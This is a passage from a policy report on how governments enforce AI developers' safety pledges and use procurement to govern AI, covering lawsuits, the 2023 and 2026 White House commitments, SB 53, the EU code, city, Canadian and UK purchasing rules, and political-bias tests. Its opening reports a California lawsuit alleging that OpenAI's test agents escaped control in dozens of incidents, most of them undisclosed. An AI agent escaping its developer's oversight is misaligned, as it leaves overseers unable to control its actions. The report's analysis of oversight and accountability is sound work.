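The FTC does not appear to have sued a frontier developer over a safety pledge. California has come closest with its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, which includes a claim that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had assured people that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but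 had publicly disclosed only 27.

Unlike the FTC, California can seek fines for a first offence. It is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main company. If the judge counted only the 50 or so undisclosed incidents, the total would be about $250,000. But California courts can instead count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

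The state's first allegations concern OpenAI's own assurances about monitoring and secure test environments. The state could win on those allegations even if the court gave no weight to the pledges OpenAI made at the White House.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the Biden administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Nine more companies joined later. Most of the eight commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best ones then available, and the companies meant to keep them until regulation addressed much the same issues.

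| Commitment | What would clearly break it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Test models internally and with outsiders | Releasing a major model without any outside testing | How much testing, and whether bad results delay a release |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | Sharing nothing | What to share, and when |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Having no safeguards against theft | How strong the security must be |
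| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | Having no way to report them | Whether to fix the flaws |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Releasing a generator with no label or watermark | How reliable the label must be |
| Publish reports on capabilities and limits | Releasing a major model without a report | How detailed the report must be |
| Prioritise research on risks to society | Almost nothing | How much to spend |
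| Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

Six of the eight commitments are specific enough that a company could break them, but mostly by doing nothing. For example, a company that ran one afternoon of outside testing could say it had kept the first commitment. Researchers have tried to measure whether the companies actually kept these promises.

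### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord on Super Intelligence contains fewer measures and describes them in more detail. Its four layers are internal controls, a safety team, an outside auditor and a board committee. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developer intends) during both training and deployment. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems the other layers find.

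The text had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force and the six signatories agreed on some. The deadlines appear in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Commitment | Deadline | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Publish a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards are |
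| Internal safety team | 31 December 2026 | The team's size and authority |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see, and when it must finish |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 | Whether to meet on time |

These dates make the Accord much easier to check than the 2023 commitments, because a signatory will either have an auditor on 1 January or not. Under the four-part test, hiring an auditor and forming a team are specific duties that fall on named companies. The duty to have controls is vaguer because each company writes its own standards. A company that promised only to "aim" for a board meeting has not clearly broken its word if the meeting is late.

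None of the four commitments carries a penalty, and none of the eight from 2023 did either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the Accord. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. He did not name the FTC, the federal agency best placed to act on a broken public promise.

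Deception law could supply the missing penalty in some cases. If a signatory tells customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls, and the auditor never had access to them, the company has made a false claim about its product. If it instead announces that it will no longer hire an auditor, it has broken the Accord, but customers who sign up afterwards know the truth. The FTC would then have to argue that the company never meant to keep the promise, or that it had misled earlier customers. Many of those customers have probably never heard of the Accord, so the case would be stronger if the company had repeated the pledge in its own sales material.

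A contract would be a simpler way to penalize a broken promise. The Energy Department and GSA finished their AI clauses before the companies signed the Accord, so neither clause could have been based on it. An agency may have added the Accord's terms to an individual contract since then, and the public might not know, because the government rarely publishes its contracts in full. The Accord acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

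### Statutes that enforce a company's own rules

California already has a law that works this way. Most of the duties in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone to kill more than 50 people. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and does not need to show that any consumer was misled.

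These frameworks began as soft law. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to publish a framework for managing severe risks. SB 53 made that promise compulsory for the largest developers. California also seems willing to enforce it. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Rob Bonta, the attorney general, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

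In the European Union, by contrast, the law sets the duties and a voluntary code describes one way to meet them. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice with a chapter on each of these subjects. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

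A signatory that ignores the EU code commits no offence by doing so, but it loses its easiest proof of compliance. The European Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers in August 2026, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. In 2025 OpenAI urged California's governor to treat developers that signed the EU code as complying with the state's rules, but SB 53 has no such exemption.

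### Does enforcement teach companies to promise less?

If a company can be punished only for breaking its own promises, it has a reason to make weaker ones. One developer covered by SB 53 might write in its framework that it will stop training if a model can help make a biological weapon, while another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures". If both keep training such a model, only the first has broken its framework. Many privacy policies are vague for a similar reason, saying that a company "may" share data with almost anyone.

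Companies have certainly weakened their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by a research group that evaluates AI models, found in an early edition that all three policies it examined set conditions for halting development or deployment, and that developers might update the policies as they learned more. Several later updates were less strict:

- In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
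- In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its security had to protect against, shortly before releasing the first model that needed the stricter security.
- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, arguing that stopping alone made little sense while competitors carried on.

The first two changes came before California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, so fear of its fines probably doesn't explain them. The third came the month after the law took effect, which fits the objection better, but Anthropic's stated reason was competition, which would have applied without the law. A $1 million fine also seems too small to have decided the matter, since it is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that these duties cover. The record shows that companies weaken promises when they become burdensome to keep, but it doesn't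 yet show how much legal enforcement adds to that.

Under SB 53, a large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing, and if it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But the law mostly specifies which subjects a framework must cover, not how strict it must be, so a vague framework can still be legal. The EU leaves less room for weak promises, because a developer that promises very little or refuses to sign the code still has to comply with the AI Act.

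## How do US states, cities and other governments use their purchasing power?

US states and cities mostly try to control AI through contract terms that bind the supplier. Canada and the United Kingdom rely more on orders to their own departments, which must assess or publicly list the AI systems they use. The European Commission has drafted model contract clauses that are optional for buyers.

| Scheme | What is mandatory | Who checks | What can follow a breach |
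|---|---|---|---|
| California's contract rules | Suppliers disclose generative AI, and agencies rate its risk before signing | The buying agency, with the state technology department for riskier systems | A rejected bid, extra terms, termination, damages |
| GovAI Coalition templates | Nothing, until a public body puts them in a contract | The public body that buys | Whatever the contract allows |
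| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments publish an impact assessment before using a system | The department, under the Treasury Board | Measures inside the government |
| EU model clauses | Nothing, until a buyer puts them in a contract | The buyer | Whatever the rest of the contract allows |
| UK algorithm register | Central government bodies publish a record of each relevant tool | The department and the government's digital staff | No fine |

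### California's contract terms

The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Introduction-4986*, a chapter of the state's administrative manual, requires every information-technology contract to include the same disclosure wording. A supplier must tell the state in writing if it will deliver generative AI, or use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract. For example, a consultant who submits a report drafted by a chatbot without human review would have to disclose that.

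Before awarding a contract, a California agency rates the AI's risk as low, moderate or high. If the risk is moderate or high, the agency must consult the California Department of Technology and evaluate the vendor for compliance with standards that include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A bidder can lose the contract for not complying with the framework, even though it is voluntary and has no pass mark.

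Riskier contracts also need extra terms. The California Department of Technology's *State Model Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025) require the contractor to measure the accuracy, relevance and bias of both the training data and the output. The contractor must hand over the measurements and the underlying data on request, and the state can audit them. OMB asks federal vendors only for summaries of this kind of information. Under the State of California's *GenAI disclosure and contract language*, agencies cannot change the terms without the state's approval. A frontier developer would probably refuse to open its training data to a customer, so an agency that wants its model has an incentive to rate the model's risk as low.

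California's standard terms are also stricter than GSA's about false answers. An early version, the California Department of General Services' *Generative AI ITGP*, makes the contractor liable for any hallucination (false or nonsensical output not based on real data) that harms what it delivers, while GSA's contractors promise only reasonable efforts. If a California contractor hides its use of AI and the effect is material, the state can treat this as a breach, add the extra terms at no cost to itself, or terminate the contract.

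California has loosened one penalty. In 2024, the California Department of General Services required bidders to file a factsheet about their AI and warned that failure to do so "will result in disqualification". The department's *Updated Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Procurement Requirements* (2025) abolished the form, and a bidder that fails to report AI now "may" be disqualified, so officials can excuse the failure whether it was accidental or deliberate.

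#### The 2026 order

In the State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), issued on 30 March, Governor Gavin Newsom gave two departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. According to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. The deadline passed in late July, and the recommendations do not appear to be public.

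Newsom asked for companies to attest to their policies and safeguards. A company can do this truthfully, and an agency could later check whether the safeguards existed. An opinion article on GovTech objects that a vendor cannot certify that a tool is free of bias before a department has configured it, which is right but applies only to a promise of unbiased results.

The order also lets California disagree with the federal government about suppliers. The state's chief information security officer must review new federal supply-chain designations, and if one looks improper, the state will help its agencies keep buying from the designated company. Newsom signed the order a few weeks after the Pentagon gave Anthropic such a designation. In June, California agreed to a deal that lets state and local agencies buy Claude at half price through a state portal, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *California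 Partners With Anthropic to Bring Claude AI Tools*.

California has kept poor records of its high-risk automated systems. State agencies report these systems to the technology department every year. They reported none in 2025 and six in 2026, including some they had missed the first time, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). An agency that doesn't recognise a system as high-risk is also unlikely to apply the stricter contract terms to it.

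### The GovAI Coalition

In 2023, privacy staff in San José, California, found that vendors were reluctant to answer questions about how their products used data. Other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met that November to work on it together, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By March 2024 the group had more than 150 local, county and state members, according to a Carnegie Endowment article (2024) co-written by a San José employee.

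The GovAI Coalition publishes two main documents for buyers. Vendors fill out the first, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, to describe what their product is for, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. The second is a set of standard contract clauses, which the coalition wrote to give agencies "more teeth". The clauses cover eleven topics, including bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. The coalition has no power over vendors, so a city has to put the clauses in its own contract and enforce them.

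### How seven cities buy AI

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024; presented at the 2025 FAccT conference) provides the best evidence on what happens in practice. Between December 2023 and June 2024, the researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also read the cities' purchasing handbooks, AI policies and templates where they could get them. They found participants through personal contacts, and large cities are over-represented in the sample.

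Much of the AI these cities used never went through competitive bidding. Employees could buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, accept free or donated ones, or "piggyback" on a contract that another government had already signed. When a purchase fell below the city's cost threshold, the city often accepted the vendor's terms without negotiating. Because the thresholds are based on cost, they can miss risky tools that are cheap or free. One city paid $5 for a generative AI pilot, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

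Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities most often acquire AI outside the formal procurement process, though their nineteen interviews can't establish what share is acquired this way. The interviews show that a city can adopt excellent contract clauses and still use plenty of AI that those clauses don't cover.

Staff also struggled to judge what vendors told them. A privacy specialist described asking for a statistical measure of a model's accuracy and then wondering, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents wrong answers. Cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a product, and several employees regretted the terms only after problems appeared.

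Many vendors would not answer cities' questions. They called the information proprietary, declined to fill in fact sheets, or refused to give accuracy figures by demographic group. Some wouldn't say whether they would train their models on the city's data. In one city with a mandatory AI review, an official rejected a vendor that refused to disclose basic performance figures. Elsewhere, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead after vendors had failed the city's standards.

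Three of the seven cities had changed how they buy AI by the time of the interviews, and most of this work was new. The findings may be less true of cities that have since joined the coalition.

### Canada's impact assessments

Canada has no general AI statute (Chambers, *Doing Business In*, 2026), but federal departments have had to follow rules on automated decisions since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels have stricter requirements. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

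A department that buys a system has the same duties as one that builds its own. It must also keep the right to test the vendor's proprietary software for an audit or court case. The directive does not bind the vendor, so the department has to negotiate for that right in the contract. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, can impose administrative measures on a department that ignores the rules.

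Departments fill in the questionnaire about their own systems, and nobody appears to have published a full audit of whether they do so when they should. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University released a register of 303 automated tools that federal bodies had used or tested. The government had published only 18 impact assessments at about that time. The directive did not cover many of the 303 tools because they were experiments, predated the rules or did not help to decide anyone's case, and nobody knows how many assessments there should have been. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* lists the timing of publication and the peer review system among the scheme's problems.

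### The United Kingdom's notes and register

The British government's procurement policy note on AI, PPN 017 (2025), suggests questions that central government buyers can ask bidders, such as whether they used AI to write the bid. Buyers do not have to ask, and they should not mark a bid down for the answer, so the note does more to warn buyers about AI than to control suppliers.

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is stricter. Government bodies use its template to describe each algorithmic tool, and any outside supplier, on a public register. The government launched the standard as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and later made it compulsory for central departments, but only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions, for example where a record would harm a supplier's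 commercial interests or help people game the system. The requirement is government policy rather than statute, and a department that publishes nothing is not fined, although it risks embarrassment.

Public criticism seems to have helped the register grow. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that the register had held only 33 records that January. By spring 2026 it held 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's website. Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* counts 136, from 73 public bodies.

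The UK government says it met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March 2025. But the target doesn't count tools that departments missed, so overlooking a tool makes the target easier to meet. California found the same weakness in its own inventory. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* describes a March 2026 evaluation of whether the records increase public trust, which is a separate question from whether any are missing.

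### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission published updated model clauses in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other systems and a commentary. The full version, *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into promises by the supplier, such as managing risks, keeping logs and allowing human oversight, and lets the buyer audit whether the supplier keeps them. It carries a disclaimer that it is a working document, not an official position, and is used at the user's own risk.

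The EU model clauses leave out payment, liability and other ordinary terms, so the buyer has to set the consequences of a breach elsewhere in the contract. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update "really minor" and finds the commentary little help in fitting the clauses into a complete contract. There appears to be no public count of the contracts that use them.

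### Can a purchasing office regulate AI?

Sanchez-Graells argues more broadly that governments ask purchasing offices to do a regulator's job without a regulator's skills, independence or powers. A buyer has to decide what an acceptable system looks like and then verify that it has received one. If its staff can't do this, they will borrow the industry's own standards, and the companies end up writing the rules. The buyer also has a conflict of interest, because it is checking software that it wants to use to save money. A contract binds only its parties, so a tenant whom a city's algorithm wrongly flags for fraud cannot enforce it. The buyer, too, cannot compel answers from a vendor that walks away. He proposes that an independent authority set mandatory requirements and check systems before public bodies use them.

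The interviews by Johnson and colleagues support his points about skills and powers. Several employees also said they should not have to bargain over minimum standards that the law could require of every vendor.

Pooled buying can close part of the gap in skills. Few small cities can afford a lawyer who understands machine learning, but 150 agencies can share one set of contract clauses. A vendor can complete the fact sheet once and send it to all of them, and it has a harder time telling any one city that its questions are unusual. The Federation of American Scientists wants states to go further by making fact sheets a condition of winning or renewing a contract, with closer review for riskier systems.

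Pooling could also make piggybacking useful. A city that joins another government's contract now usually gives up the chance to add AI terms. If the original contract contained strong terms, every city that joined later would get them without negotiating. Weak terms would spread just as easily, and large buyers do not always insist on strong ones. GSA, for example, softened its clause after companies objected.

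None of this gives a city's reviewer the authority to overrule a department head or applies the standard terms to a $5 purchase. A city can fix both problems by changing its own rules, for example by also requiring reviews of free tools. Judging the answers is harder because the shared templates don't set an acceptable error rate, so each city has to choose its own.

A city could ask for an independent assessor's report instead of interpreting a vendor's figures itself. In September 2026 Newsom signed laws that set up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework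 is getting even stronger* (2026). California is moving towards the outside regulation that Sanchez-Graells recommends while keeping its contract terms. The two work together reasonably well, since a regulator can set minimum standards and a buyer can add terms for its own use.

### A city's bargaining power against a frontier developer

Suppose a city buys a chatbot for 5,000 employees at $30 a month each. It would pay $1.8 million a year, less than 0.01% of the revenue of a developer that takes in $20 billion annually. If 150 cities of that size bought together, they would spend $270 million a year, or about 1.4% of the developer's revenue. The developer would want the joint contract but would not retrain its main model to get it.

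Cities are more likely to get terms that require little of the developer, such as a promise not to train on their data, a shorter retention period or advance notice of new versions. Even California, which has far more to spend, has mainly announced commercial benefits from its deal with Anthropic: the discount, staff training and technical support.

A city has much more influence over a company that sells mostly to governments, such as a maker of gunshot detectors, because losing a few cities as customers could hurt the company badly. But if that company builds its product on a frontier model, it may have no more influence over the model's developer than the city does.

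Refusing to buy works best when a city can do without the product. One city in the study stopped paying for Zoom because it disliked the AI notetaker. Other cities found AI features in office software they already depended on. They had signed the contracts before those features existed, and they had trouble switching the features off.

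## Have these routes changed what developers do?

There is little evidence so far that procurement rules, grant conditions or guidance have changed how frontier developers build or test the models they sell to everyone. Studies of older purchasing rules suggest that such effects are possible, but the government had far more economic weight in those cases than it has in AI.

### What would count as evidence

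A developer changes its behaviour when it trains a model differently, runs a new test, publishes something it used to keep private, or delays a release. To credit a rule with the change, a researcher should show that it came after the developer learned of the rule, and that companies the rule doesn't cover did not make the same change at the same time. Suppose agencies start asking for bias tests in January and a developer publishes one in March. If a competitor with no federal customers published one in February, something else probably prompted both.

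A developer can do much of what M-26-04 requires by sending the contracting officer documents it already publishes. Crowell & Moring calls the memorandum relatively limited because it bans no particular model and only requires vendors to supply information. Paperwork can still have some effect, since a manager who has to write "we did not test this" may decide to run the test. But defense contractors' inflated cybersecurity scores show that paperwork can improve without any change to the product.

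In a footnote, OMB lets agencies use vendors' disclosures to compare bids if they state this in the solicitation. That could have a stronger effect on developers, who would then have a reason to improve their results, not just report them. No agency appears to have announced an award decided by comparing disclosures.

### Green buildings

The argument for governing AI through procurement depends on suppliers also applying the government's standards to what they sell other customers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, tested a similar idea in construction. Between 2001 and 2008, some California cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a private rating system that awards points for features such as water efficiency. The policies in the study did not require private builders to meet the standard.

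Cities that adopt such policies tend to be larger, richer and greener, so private builders there might have chosen LEED anyway. Simcoe and Toffel therefore matched 26 adopting cities with 180 others with similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses on the road. For each year a policy had been in force, private builders in the adopting cities registered about 2.1 more buildings for LEED than those in the matched cities, which the study reports as a 30% increase.

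In cities that had no policy but bordered one that did, private registrations were 12% higher than in those cities' own matched group. A city government that favors green buildings might give private ones faster permits, but it can't do that in the next town, so its permitting can't explain the increase there.

Simcoe and Toffel think the policies broke a deadlock. Builders were slow to commit to LEED without architects who understood it, and architects had little reason to train without clients. City projects supplied the first clients. Adopting cities had about 22% more accredited professionals, though that estimate is less certain.

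When the study instead compared cities before and after adoption, the effect was positive but not statistically significant in the adopting cities, while it remained significant in neighbouring cities. Registration also records only an intention to certify a building, and the evidence that LEED buildings cost less to run is mixed.

Simcoe and Toffel warn against extending their findings to markets where the government buys little, the direct benefits are few, or the standards are already mature. AI standards are not yet mature, since nobody has settled on a way to measure a model's political bias. A large federal buyer that chose one test could give the industry a common method. But government accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, and it accounts for a much smaller share of AI revenue.

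### Hiring by federal contractors

From 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, Executive Order 11246 required federal contractors to work actively to prevent job discrimination. Larger contractors had to compare their staff with the qualified local workforce, set goals where minorities were under-represented, and update a written plan every year.

Miller (2017), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, followed workplaces from 1978 to 2004 as their companies became and stopped being contractors. Five years after the order first covered a workplace, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. It rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the company was last recorded as a contractor.

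Miller found that the increase continued at the same rate whether or not companies later won another contract, so hope of winning one may not have been the reason. He suggests that they had invested in better ways of finding and assessing applicants, which were still worth using after the duty ended. A developer might likewise keep running an automated bias test after it is no longer required, since most of the cost is in building it.

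The government achieved this with few inspections, reviewing only about 1% of covered workplaces in 2004. But the order applied to all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no government work, and contractors employed about a quarter of the US workforce. By contrast, most duties in the AI clauses apply only to the product the government is buying.

The effect may also have faded. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (2022) applied a research design based on Miller's to data from 2000 to 2014 and found no effect on hiring or employment shares for any minority group. The two periods overlap by only five years, so both results could be right. If so, a purchasing rule that once worked may stop working when officials and market conditions change.

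### Accessible technology

The older rule closest in subject matter is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which requires the federal government's technology to be accessible to employees and members of the public with disabilities (U.S. Access Board, *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, 2026). On paper, it is much stronger than an OMB memorandum because agencies have had to apply detailed technical standards to their purchases since 2001, and disabled people can file complaints and sue.

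Yet agencies comply poorly with Section 508. GSA's *FY 2025 Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment*, which drew on responses from 212 agencies and components, puts average conformance at 1.96 on a five-point scale. About half of agencies said they did not routinely test their technology for accessibility. GSA found that, among the most viewed items, 37% of public web pages, 37% of documents and 45% of videos fully conformed. A page with a single defect does not fully conform, so many of the nonconforming pages may still be usable. The previous assessment reported an average of 1.74, but GSA has since changed its criteria, so the increase isn't reliable evidence of progress.

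According to GSA, almost half of agencies "sometimes", "rarely" or "never" check whether contractors delivered accessible products. Vendors commonly fill in a standard accessibility report, so an agency can have a complete file on a product that nobody has tested.

These figures describe the government's own technology, including web pages its staff wrote, so they don't measure whether Section 508 led software companies to make more accessible products, though it may well have. But if agencies still don't check accessibility after more than twenty years, they will probably struggle to check neutrality, because it is harder to find out whether a chatbot is fair to both parties than whether a blind employee can use a form.

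### What companies do without enforcement

How well companies keep unenforceable promises is a baseline for judging what enforcement adds. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

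The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, scored 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it describes average 17%.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, since companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some high scores are also weak evidence of what companies did. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, partly because half of them made no such products and passed automatically.

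The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, but the first group included most of the leading developers, which may have had more safety staff all along. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they did differently because of the pledge.

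#### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose across 100 items, from the sources of their training data to how people use their models. The average score was 40.7, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023, the index's first year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that part of the fall comes from harder questions and new companies, since the 2025 index was the first to change its criteria. But some developers also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

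Companies that sell mainly to other businesses took the top three places in the index. This somewhat supports the idea that customers can get developers to disclose information, though a company may also publish more because openness helps it sell. Federal customers had no obvious similar effect, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had federal deals and all scored near the middle. The index came out in the same month as M-26-04, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring the memorandum's effect.

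The researchers have no legal power, but when they invited developers to submit reports in a standard form in 2024, those that did disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. A federal agency with money to spend should be able to get at least that much by asking equally specific questions.

### The political-bias tests

The most likely effect of federal AI procurement on developers so far is that two of them published tests for political bias. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which contains a neutrality principle, on 23 July 2025. OpenAI published its test on 9 October, and Anthropic followed on 13 November. Both companies were selling to federal agencies at the time.

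OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political positions ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults, such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier ones. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to users showed political bias, but most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher.

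Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing sides, such as an essay defending each party's health policy. A model that writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, two Anthropic models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic ran some models with their usual system prompts and others without, so the small differences in score mean little.

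| | OpenAI | Anthropic | M-26-04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 October 2025 | 13 November 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Questions | About 500, from five political positions | 1,350 pairs, from two opposing sides | "Prompt pairs", as an example |
| What counts as bias | Five faults in a single answer | Unequal help, missing counterarguments, refusals | The vendor decides |
| Grader | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, with checks by two other models | Not specified |
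| Can an agency insist on it? | No | No | It can ask, but OMB doesn't require it to |

OMB's example of a bias evaluation, "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics", closely resembles the method Anthropic had published four weeks earlier. Anthropic may therefore have influenced the memorandum more than the reverse. The resemblance could also be a coincidence, since researchers have long used matched pairs to detect discrimination.

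Neither test measures whether an answer is true. A model that invented equally convincing evidence for both parties could do well on Anthropic's test and still fail the order's other principle, truth-seeking.

#### Did the executive order cause them?

The order does not appear to have prompted either project, since both were under way before it was issued. Anthropic had trained Claude to be politically even-handed since early 2024 and had reported paired-prompt results for each new model since February 2025. In *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published eight days before the order, OpenAI announced that it was developing new bias tests. GPT-5 came out two weeks after the order, so the order can hardly explain much of the model's improvement.

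The order may still have affected what the companies published and when. Anthropic automated its test and released it for others to use. It also added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's system prompt, which changed how the product behaves. The new instructions applied on Claude.ai, the company's own website and app, but customers who build on Claude through its programming interface don't have to use them. It therefore seems less likely that Anthropic made the change mainly to satisfy federal agencies.

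Political pressure is a second possible explanation. Fortune (2025) linked Anthropic's announcement to the administration's campaign against "woke AI". That campaign began before July, with a January 2025 executive order that called for AI free from ideological bias. A developer might want to avoid a hostile investigation or an angry presidential post even if it sold nothing to the government. Because the same officials controlled the purchasing rules, fear of losing a contract is hard to separate from fear of the administration in general.

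Companies also had a commercial reason to work on political bias. Harrison (2025), published two months before the order, reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought popular models leaned left, and more users trusted the models when researchers prompted them to be neutral. By 2026 Anthropic was citing the US midterms and other elections to explain its continuing work on bias.

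Both companies had probably begun this work for their users and their public image, and the order likely gave them a reason to speed it up and publicise it. Internal documents could change that view, as could evidence that developers with federal contracts acted differently from those without them, but nobody appears to have made that comparison.

### Government versions, disclosures and refusals

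Developers do make separate versions of their products for government buyers, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov and Google's Gemini for Government. But these versions mostly meet needs other than compliance with AI principles, such as security, and Claude Gov came before both the order and the memorandum.

A developer that builds a separate version of its model for government can satisfy an agency without changing the public model, which makes government standards less likely to spread. An agency may not need a separate version, because it could make its assistant more neutral by adding its own instructions to the model. OMB's list of optional topics includes tools that let customers do this. Hickok complains that the public can't see what the government versions contain or how agencies have tested them.

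No developer appears to have published a new kind of disclosure for federal buyers, though vendors may have sent some to agencies privately. According to Hickok, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, then published a model card that acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what the company had done about it. By March 2026, the updated card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Agencies were using Grok throughout, so their business doesn't seem to have made xAI more open about bias, the subject of the president's order.

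If a developer refused to sell to the government because of a clause, that would be good evidence that the clause was burdensome. No developer appears to have publicly turned down federal work over the Unbiased AI Principles. Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 was over the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits on use. Other companies objected to GSA's neutrality terms, but GSA removed most of those terms before anyone had to decide whether to sign.

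### How much of developers' revenue is federal?

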